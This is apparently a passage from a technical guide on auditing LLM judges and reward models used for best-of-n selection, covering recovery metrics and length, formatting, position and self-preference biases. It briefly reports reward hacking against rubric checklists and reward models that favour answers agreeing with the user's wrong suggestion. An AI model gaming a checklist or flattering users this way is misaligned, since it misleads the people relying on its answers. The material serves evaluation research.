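|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above its 21.0% on the main set, but forty prompts are too few to say what the judge would recover in general. The more useful comparison is between the two formats on the same prompts, though chance could produce an 11-point difference there. The tests show that a developer cannot assume the best-of-2 gain will hold in best-of-4, and that a full set of comparisons uses more than twice as many tokens.

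Most of these results also come from candidates written by different models or under different system prompts, whereas a typical best-of-n system draws all its candidates from one generator with one prompt. Landesberg ran a pilot in that setting, with four fresh draws from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. Top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is tiny, but the results give no reason to think that selection gets easier when one generator writes all the candidates.

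The reference is also a weak point. Landesberg takes the released scores as true quality without relabeling any responses, and the pilot's reference is a model. A judge that has the same preferences as the source of the reference will appear to select better than it does.

### Other tests of judges as selectors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges on the usual deployment task. For each prompt, one generator wrote ten answers: a greedy answer, made by always taking the most likely next token, and nine random draws. The tasks covered mathematics, code and instruction following. The researchers measured the judge's gain from the greedy answer instead of from a random one:

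helpfulness = (judge − greedy) / (perfect − greedy)

The best judge scored 0.177. Four of the ten scored below zero, so a user would have done better taking the greedy answer than using any of those four. Random choice scored −0.193, since a random draw is on average worse than the greedy answer. If random choice is used as the zero point instead of the greedy answer, the best judge scores (0.177 + 0.193)/(1 + 0.193), or roughly 31%, which is similar to Landesberg's figures. On the mathematics tasks where the researchers could count final answers, no judge reliably beat a majority vote.

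The same study shows that an ordinary benchmark can mislead a developer choosing a judge. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only 4% in accuracy on RewardBench, but as selectors they scored 0.039 and 0.177, respectively. Zhou and colleagues note that RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often identify the better one by its formatting or style. Answers from the same generator offer fewer such clues.

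All of the judges in that study are open models from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges also miss some of the available gains. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (August 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested selection rules on 16,278 difficult questions, nearly all multiple-choice and many from science and medicine. They replayed the rules on 81,390 fixed sets of eight answers, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both generator and judge.

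| How the system picks from eight answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's ranking, randomly shuffled | 42.47% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| The judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95% |

The judge's first choice scored nearly 27 points higher than random selection, but a vote scored 21 points higher without any judge. When answers can be counted, the judge should therefore be compared with a vote.

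The judge's advantage over voting also depended on how often the generator was right. Its first choice beat the vote by 6 to 8 points on questions where up to five-eighths of the generator's answers were correct, but lost by 3.2 points on questions where a larger share were correct. On the hardest questions, where correct answers were rarest, the judge ranked a correct answer below a wrong one more often than above it. To check whether this happened only because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones in the list, Ji and colleagues gave the judge lists with exactly two correct and six wrong answers. Its accuracy still fell as the generator's success rate on the question fell. Their explanation is that when a generator rarely solves a question, its wrong answers are also harder to tell from correct ones.

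The judge improved accuracy much more when the generator's reasoning mode was off. With sixteen answers per question from Mimo v2.5 without reasoning, the DeepSeek judge raised accuracy from 20.3% under majority voting to 57.7%. With reasoning on, it raised accuracy on the same questions from 61.8% to 64.8%.

*Time to REFLECT* tested judges on the long work of research agents. Judges lost accuracy when they faced several flawed alternatives instead of one, and the loss was larger when they compared full records of an agent's steps than when they compared finished reports. However, the researchers planted the flaws in otherwise sound runs and counted ties as failures, so the figures measure whether a judge notices a known defect more than how it would choose among natural drafts.

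These studies agree that judges capture only part of the possible gain from selection, but they disagree about whether developers can use a public benchmark to choose a judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that resembles selection more closely than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer among four, for which chance is 25%. The top reward model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Average scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-n sampling.

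*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found much weaker correlations between reward models' benchmark rankings and their best-of-n rankings when quality depends on an individual user's preferences. The correlations were 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of the other two it tested.

Benchmark rankings plausibly transfer well when the deployment task resembles the benchmark, as mathematics and factual questions do, and poorly when people want different things. Even with a correlation of 0.87 across judges, we can't tell how much any of them will recover on a particular shop's messages.

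### How to audit a judge

An audit needs prompts, candidates and labels from the system's own setting. The following procedure produces all the measures defined above.

1. Draw prompts at random from real use. For each one, generate as many candidates as the system will, using the same generator, system prompt and sampling settings. Leave out planted bad answers, and keep the prompts on which every candidate looks alike.
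2. Label every candidate for each sampled prompt, because the result of perfect selection depends on the ones the judge rejects. The people who label should see candidates in random order and without the judge's scores. Have a second person label some of them, to see how far the reference itself can be trusted.
3. Run the judge exactly as it will run in production, including the selection rule and the tie-break. Then shuffle its scores among the candidates for each prompt and select again. The result should match random choice, as it did for Ji and colleagues, and if it doesn't, there is an error in the code.
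4. Report recovery with an interval, top-1 accuracy, the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, and how often candidates share the top score. Give the average quality of the selected answers next to that of a single draft and, where answers can be counted, of a majority vote. Recovery of 60% is worth little if perfect selection would improve the answers by only one point in a hundred.

If the system draws sixteen candidates and labeling them all is too expensive, labels for four give an estimate of best-of-4 only.

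The interval has to be calculated by resampling whole prompts, because four answers to one prompt are not independent evidence. Landesberg uses a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's candidates together, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then computes recovery for that sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When two judges are run on the same candidates, bootstrapping the difference between them is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

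Landesberg also re-estimated recovery with labels for only some of the 5,000 prompts.

| Labeled prompts | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8–23.2% |
| About 2,500 | 20.0% | 17.0–23.0% |
| About 1,250 | 22.2% | 18.1–26.2% |
| About 500 | 23.2% | 17.3–29.1% |

The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. Scaling these figures to smaller samples gives a margin of about ±10 points for 200 prompts, ±15 for 100, and ±30 for the 24 prompts in Landesberg's pilot. The pilot's recovery of 2.2% could therefore have come from a useful judge or a harmful one.

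One hundred prompts would only just distinguish a judge that recovers about 20% from random choice. Two hundred prompts with four candidates each, or 800 labels, are a reasonable minimum for deciding whether to use a judge, and about 500 prompts give its recovery to within 6 points. These margins come from one data set. When the candidates for a prompt differ little in quality, the denominator of recovery is small and the interval will be wider, so a team should compute the interval on its first 100 prompts before deciding how many more to label.

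## How selection enlarges a judge's bias

Drawing more candidates can make it easier to find outputs that exploit a judge's errors. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about reward models. For a preference such as length bias, a short calculation shows how large the effect is and when it outweighs the gain in quality.

### A worked model

Suppose the judge's score for a candidate is

S = Q + b·L + noise

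Q is true quality, with an average of 0, and L is length, measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. The number b is how many points the judge adds for each standard deviation of length. Q, L and the noise are normally distributed and independent, so longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, and any points the judge adds for length are bias.

The variance of the scores has three parts:

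Var(S) = Var(Q) + b² + Var(noise)

On average, the highest of n scores is e_n·sd(S) above the mean, where sd(S) is the standard deviation of the scores and e_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e_n is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.42 for n = 8 and 1.77 for n = 16.

Quality, length and noise contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to their shares of the variance. The term b·L has a share of b²/Var(S), so it supplies e_n·b²/sd(S) points of the lead. Dividing by b gives the length itself:

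expected length shift = e_n · b / sd(S)

Quality has a share of Var(Q)/Var(S), which gives

expected quality gain = e_n · Var(Q) / sd(S)

Suppose b = 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the candidates vary a lot in quality, with sd(Q) = 1, then sd(S) = √(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.5. If they are nearly equal, with sd(Q) = 0.2, then sd(S) = √(0.04 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.14.

| n | Varied candidates: quality gain | Varied candidates: length shift | Near-equal candidates: quality gain | Near-equal candidates: length shift |
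|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Suppose the support assistant's drafts average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40. With the same judge, best-of-16 returns a draft of about 144 words when the candidates vary in quality and about 151 when they are nearly equal. When the candidates hardly differ in quality, length is the largest real difference the judge can respond to, so the user gets a longer answer that is barely better.

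Reducing the judge's noise does not lower the ratio of length shift to quality gain. If the judge averages its scores over enough runs to remove the noise, selecting among sixteen near-equal candidates gives a quality gain of 0.13 and a length shift of 1.64. Removing the noise increases both by the same factor, because their ratio, b/Var(Q), does not depend on the noise or on n.

The calculation so far assumes that extra length does not make an answer worse for the user. If each standard deviation of length makes an answer worse by c points, the net gain is e_n·(Var(Q) − b·c)/sd(S). For the near-equal candidates, the gain is negative when c exceeds 0.08, and the user would then be better off with a single draft.

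In either version, the gain is a constant multiplied by e_n, which increases with every added candidate, so quality either always rises or always falls. Accuracy peaked in the earlier example with score bands only because the false promises were at the very top of the scale. A straight-line relation between score and quality rules out that pattern.

### Close calls are where bias decides

Tests of real judges support the claim about near-equal candidates. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, a cheap new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Each model judged pairs of answers with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a claimed majority opinion. For most cues, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above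 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and fake citations, which flipped even confident verdicts when attached to the better answer.

Four of the cues also each shifted the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. A test that counts only changed verdicts misses these shifts, but they can change which of several close candidates wins when a selection rule compares scores.

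### Length bias in reward models

In the worked model, the correlation between score and length among candidates for one prompt is b/sd(S), which is 0.33 for the varied candidates and 0.44 for the near-equal ones. The expected length shift is e_n times this correlation, so a developer can estimate the shift from logged scores and word counts without labeling anything.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlations for five reward models, using 64 candidates for each of 512 general instructions and 807 grade-school math problems. For n = 64, e_n is about 2.34, which gives the shifts below, in standard deviations of length.

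| Reward model | Instructions: correlation | Instructions: implied shift | Math: correlation | Math: implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | +0.31 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | +0.21 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | +0.15 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.14 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

The implied shifts assume normal distributions and include any extra length that better answers need. Even so, every correlation is weaker than in the worked example, and three of the ten shifts are toward shorter answers, though two of those are close to zero. The DeBERTa model, released in 2023, is the only one with a clear length preference on both tasks. The strong length correlations that researchers reported around that time are more typical of reward models like this one than of current ones.

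A correlation over all prompts would have been misleading, because selection takes place within each prompt. On the same instruction candidates, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.32 when they pooled all prompts and 0.10 within prompts.

Developers have trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and some are now biased against long answers. For each math problem in a set, Fein and colleagues built a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184, and a correct answer that a model had lengthened to about 477. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

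All five reward models also preferred confident answers and answers that agreed with the user. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly, depending on the model. If a customer writes "I assume I can still return this?", such a judge may score the false promise highly.

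### Formatting, length and position in prompted judges

Early prompted judges favored longer answers and heavier formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted words in answers that GPT-4 had compared for the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239. The gap was smaller for human voters on Chatbot Arena, at 192 words against 160. These gaps alone don't establish bias, because the longer answers may have been better. The researchers therefore also compared answers with copies that had only one feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time.

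In *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same name by Shi and colleagues), Soumik (2026) ran similar controlled tests on five judges from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, one answer used Markdown (simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. In another 50 pairs, a model had expanded one answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature (Markdown or added length) minus the share for the version without it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the version with it.

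| Judge | Markdown over prose | Expanded over short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges clearly favored Markdown. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared the versions in 30 pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for math and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing.

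The length scores are less certain. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach about ±0.28, so neither negative score differs reliably from zero. The data do show that the judges differ, with Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro well above zero. The prompt also matters. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before deciding, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

In larger tests, newer judges penalized padding. Lukassen and colleagues took 500 pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer, and padded one of the two. They counted how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond those that changed when they sent the original prompt twice. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, padding the weaker answer changed at most 3 verdicts per 100. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19, and median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded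 answers. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the weaker answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better one was.

Emotional tone affected these judges even more strongly. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut median accuracy from 97% to 30%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the padded and the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so the padding results show the bias that remained despite that instruction. Best-of-n with one of these judges would probably favor plain, compact answers, which a developer who had read only about verbosity bias would not expect.

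Position bias has shrunk in prompted judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the judges from 2026. In Soumik's test, position scores were at most 0.04, but the two answers were identical, which makes a tie an easy verdict. For the typed decision models, swapping still changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. Their median price is 1/37 that of the 2026 language model judges, which makes them tempting for large candidate pools, where a system makes the most comparisons.

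A judge's accuracy doesn't reveal how biased it is. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained a feature and the better one lost it, then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. For length, the share ranged from 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, an older model fine-tuned for judging. For attractive formatting, it ranged from 12.2% to 61.9%. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate on the original pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but averaged over all the features tested, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

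### Information or padding

Headset reply C is longer than reply A because it explains the exception for faulty items, and a judge should reward that explanation. Three sentences of apology would add the same length without adding information.

To separate the two cases, Soumik added 25 pairs, each containing an original answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the original in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Llama and the Gemini models therefore rewarded extra length whether or not it added information, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rewarded it only when it added information. Claude's slight preference for the shorter version of a padded answer may not be an error, since many readers share it.

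Length and content are harder to separate in natural answers, because they grow together. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tried to separate them statistically in 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. They measured each answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacked, then estimated how each measure changed the answer's chance of being chosen with the other held constant. Researchers who read the answers chose the one with more unique content 4.2 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of difference. Length by itself had no significant effect on their choices. Two of the four model judges tested, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers even with content held constant, and all four gave unique content much more weight than the human readers did.

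The human results suggest that a preference for longer answers is justified when it reflects their content. But the judges' strong preference for unique content may also be a problem. Unlike the judges, the human readers could open the cited sources, so a judge might reward an additional claim that a reader would check and reject.

Checklists can create the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes criteria that require something to be present from those that require it to be absent. Longer answers met more of the presence criteria, but length had almost no relation to meeting the absence criteria. During training against such a checklist, average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The added text contained more claims, any of which could be wrong. These are correlations from training, but best-of-n selection against the same checklist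 would favor the drafts that mention the most. If the shop's checklist gives credit for mentioning the deadline, the exception, the receipt and the refund method, a reply that covers all four and gets one wrong can beat a reply that gives the customer the one fact they need.

### Self-preference

Many judges score their own model's answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked sets of eight answers to medical questions. Every judge, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to software agents, measures how much higher a judge scores itself than the other models, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores to adjust for strictness and real quality. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was 0.83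 points, about twice the distance between the first and second models on the leaderboard. The same judge ranked another model from its own vendor second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

Reasoning models can still favor their own answers when judging. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found this bias in two reasoning models after comparing judges' verdicts with reference judgments, so that a model correctly recognizing its own good work didn't count as bias.

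Other work casts doubt on how general the pattern is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text but detected no additional preference for their own. It also reviews earlier studies that disagree. In one test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. In another, judges that never saw their own output still favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that judges that distinguish quality well can be biased for or against their own output. Nobody can therefore assume which way a particular judge is biased.

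Fein and colleagues' results show how a family preference can arise without self-recognition. They measured how typical each answer was of a given language model compared with nine others, and correlated that with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, even though two of them are built on Llama and one on DeBERTa. They suggest that reward models may learn the styles of the models that wrote their training data.

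Whether this bias affects best-of-n depends on where the candidates come from. If one model writes all of them and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the winner doesn't change. The bonus still matters under a threshold rule, because higher scores let more wrong answers pass. But the bonus may also differ between drafts from the same model. *A Shared Taste* cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Drafts from one model vary in predictability, so such a judge would favor the most predictable one.

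If the candidates come from several models, the bonus directly affects the choice, and its effect grows with the size of the pool. Suppose two models of equal quality each write the same number of drafts, and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to one model's scores. With one draft from each, the judge picks the favored model's draft about 58% of the time. This rises to 62% with four drafts from each and 66% with sixteen.

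### Measuring the returned answers directly

Zhang and colleagues also measured bias in the selected answers, which pairwise tests and correlations show only indirectly. They trained a reward model to favor bold text and lists by adding biased examples to its training data, 0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists. When two answers differed only in the feature, the model chose the one with bold text 83% of the time and the one with lists 80% of the time. When they used the model for best-of-n selection, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

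The worked model explains why the bias was strong in pairs but the drift was moderate. When two answers differ only in bold text, even a tiny bonus decides the verdict. Natural candidates also differ in content, and those differences can outweigh the bonus, which is why the formula divides b by sd(S). Selection also cannot return a feature that none of the candidates has, or increase one that they all share. Because the researchers planted this bias, their figures confirm the mechanism but do not show how much an ordinary judge would shift the answers.

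### Plotting the drift

A developer can measure the drift in a particular system by plotting the average of each feature in the selected answers against n. One set of N scored candidates per prompt is enough for every n up to N. Sort the candidates from lowest to highest score. If the system had drawn a random n of them, the candidate in place r would have won with probability

C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

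where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When scores tie, their candidates share these probabilities equally.

Suppose replies A, B, C and D about the headset have 40, 120, 90 and 20 words. The judge ranks them, from lowest to highest, D, A, C, B. For n = 2, the chance of being selected is 0 for D, 1/6 for A, 2/6 for C and 3/6 for B, so the selected reply averages 96.7 words. The shop's staff would put B last, with D, A and C above it. Applying the same formula to the staff's order gives the comparison curve.

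| n | Words, selected by the judge | Words, selected by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 96.7 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 120.0 | 90.0 |

Selection by true quality also ends with a reply longer than average, because the best reply explains the exception. Without this second curve, a developer might count those useful words as bias. A real plot averages the curves over all prompts in the *pilot*, the small labeled sample the team uses to measure the judge. The team estimates the margin of error by resampling whole prompts.

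The distance between the curves understates the bias when the judge is noisy. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, with sd(Q) = 1 and the same noise as before. With n = 16, selecting by true quality lengthens the answer by 0.53 standard deviations. A noisy judge with no bias recovers less of the quality gain, so it lengthens the answer by only 0.37. A judge with b = 0.5 lengthens it by 0.88. Its recovery is 72%, so better quality explains 0.72 × 0.53, or 0.38, and the remaining 0.50 is the bias amplification. Subtracting one curve from the other would give only 0.35. Multiplying the shift under true quality by the judge's recovery before subtracting corrects for this.

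Word count, headings, bold text, lists, hedging phrases and the model that wrote the answer are each worth plotting as a separate curve. Position depends on the order of the candidates rather than their text, so for a judge that sees several candidates at once, it is useful to plot how often each slot wins when the system shuffles the order. Without position bias, each of n slots should win about 1/n of the time.

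Only the comparison with true quality needs human labels. A team can draw the judge's own curves from the logged scores and texts of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, and can redraw them whenever it changes the judge, its prompt or the generator.

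## Reducing the judge's bias before selecting

Once the curves show what a judge favors besides quality, a team can try to correct the bias before using the judge to select outputs. The easiest corrections change only the prompt. Others adjust the scores, change the reward model, or use different judges.

### Rubrics and required reasoning

A rubric lists the criteria that count, which leaves the judge less room to reward headings or length. The prompt can also require the judge to analyze the answers before it gives a verdict. Either method takes a single call, though the rubric adds to the judge's input and the analysis adds to its output.

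Soumik compared nine ways of prompting or combining the five judges whose Markdown and length preferences appear above, including the plain baseline prompt. The main results cover a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, judging each pair in both orders, and all three together. Each cell gives the change in agreement with human labels, in percentage points, first for 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and then for 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

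| Judge | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +0.7 / −7.5 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +3.0 / −6.5 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +4.7 / −1.5 | +7.5 / +1.0 |

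With 400 pairs, a gain of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, so the rubric alone had no clear benefit. Reasoning helped Claude a great deal and did not lower any judge's agreement on either set. Using all three gave the best MT-Bench results. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, slightly above Claude's 69.5% at about $0.015. But the same combination lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points.

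Some of the MT-Bench gains may not carry over to selection. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, and a judge got credit for answering "tie" on those pairs. Flash went from 17 ties to 65 with the combined method, so part of its gain may come from matching those ties. Claude's gain from reasoning is more promising, because its ties fell from 98 to 14 while its agreement rose.

Reasoning also weakened the preference for Markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. But length scores rose for four of the five judges and stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 50 pairs per score, each of these changes is uncertain, but no prompt reduced length bias in all the judges.

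Models built to reason at length also resist misleading features better than older judges do. In tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini lost 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 35%. General ability may explain most of that gap, since Kimi-K2-Instruct, which does not reason at length before judging, lost only 12.4%.

A more detailed prompt can change which errors a judge makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models from 2025 and 2026 check answers to 600 difficult questions against an answer key. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Long instructions and many examples reduced that share to 52% but barely changed accuracy. A team that rewrites the prompt of an accept-or-reject judge therefore has to measure again how often it accepts wrong answers.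 Lowering the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference, but this may not hold for judges that aren't given the correct answers.

### Judging in both orders

Soumik's method judges each pair in both orders, keeps the verdict if the two calls agree, and otherwise records a tie. On LLMBar, it lowered every judge's agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. One answer is always better in that set, so every tie counts as an error.

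The loss depends on how the system handles a tie. When the two orders disagree, one call has picked the better answer and the other the worse one. Breaking the tie at random is right half the time, and so is a single call in a random order on the same pair. With plain verdicts, the second call therefore doubles the computation without raising expected accuracy. Shuffling the order before a single call requires no extra judge calls and also stops either candidate from having a systematic advantage.

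The second call is useful when the system acts on a disagreement between the two orders, for example by averaging the judge's probabilities over both, as described earlier, or by sending the pair to a further comparison. Returning the first draft whenever the orders disagree would discard many correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better.

### Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts

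If a judge gives points for length, a team can estimate how many and take them off. The four headset replies average 67.5 words and a score of 7. The least-squares slope is

slope = Σ (words − 67.5)(score − 7) / Σ (words − 67.5)² = 270 / 6,275 = 0.043 points per word

The adjusted score is the original minus 0.043 × (words − 67.5).

| Reply | Words | Score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
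| A: correct but curt | 40 | 7 | +1.2 | 8.2 |
| B: false promise | 120 | 9 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| C: correct, with the exception | 90 | 8 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| D: look at the website | 20 | 4 | +2.0 | 6.0 |

The winner changes from B to A. The customer no longer gets B's false promise, but doesn't get C, the best reply, because the correction also lowers C's score for the words that explain the exception. A weaker correction wouldn't make C win. B wins if the system subtracts less than 58% of the adjustment, and A wins if it subtracts more. B's lead over C comes from B's warmth, which a length correction cannot target.

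Four points are also too few to fit a line reliably. Without reply D, the slope falls to 0.024 and B narrowly wins, so the result depends on a reply that nobody would choose. It is safer to estimate one slope from many prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average score and average length.

Even when the slope is estimated precisely, subtracting the length effect removes too much if longer answers really are better. In the worked model with sixteen varied candidates, a length bonus of b = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3 between quality and length, the slope of score on length is 0.8, of which 0.5 is the judge's bonus and 0.3 is real quality.

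| Score used to select | Recovery | Length shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72% | 0.88 |
| Minus the judge's bonus only | 71% | 0.37 |
| Minus everything length predicts | 66% | 0 |
| True quality | 100% | 0.53 |

Subtracting the full slope lowers recovery by 6 points and makes the selected answers too short. If length had no relation to quality, the same correction would raise recovery from 67% to 71%. Subtracting only the bonus is a smaller correction, but the team needs quality labels to separate the bonus from the rest of the slope, by regressing the score on length and quality together. Even this correction lowers recovery slightly in this example, because some preference for length helps a noisy judge when longer answers tend to be better. It is still worthwhile if users dislike the extra words for reasons that the quality labels don't measure.

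### Comparing candidates of similar length

The system can also avoid estimating a slope by sorting candidates into length bands and having the judge compare only candidates in the same band. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a similar control when testing biases other than length, keeping only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

The bands still produce several winners. If the headset replies fall into a short band with A and D and a long band with B and C, A and B score highest in their bands, and the judge's bias toward length may still decide between them. The team can avoid this by choosing one target band in advance, based on the lengths of answers that its staff rated highly. A band of 60 to 100 words would leave only C.

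Narrow bands leave the judge fewer candidates to choose from. If four of sixteen drafts fall in the target band, the expected maximum e_n falls from 1.77 to 1.03. In the worked model with varied candidates and no relation between quality and length, the quality gain falls from 1.18 to about 0.73, even though the length bias is gone. Bands therefore sacrifice a lot of quality when drafts differ widely in quality. The loss is small when drafts are nearly equal, so the control over length may be worth having.

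### Editing a reward model

With access to a reward model's weights, a developer can intervene before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues start from the model's final hidden state h, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the reward. They average h over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe. They then remove the part of every answer's hidden state that lies along p:

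h(corrected) = h − (p · h) p

The method needs a few hundred contrasting examples but no retraining, and it adds almost no computation per score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) compared this probe in best-of-64 selection with a calibration from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. A small Llama model generated the candidates. The length-adjusted win rates below show how often the answer chosen by the corrected reward model beat the one chosen by the uncorrected model on 512 general instructions. The other columns give accuracy on 807 grade-school math problems.

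| Reward model | Win rate: probe | Win rate: calibration | Math: uncorrected | Math: probe | Math: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

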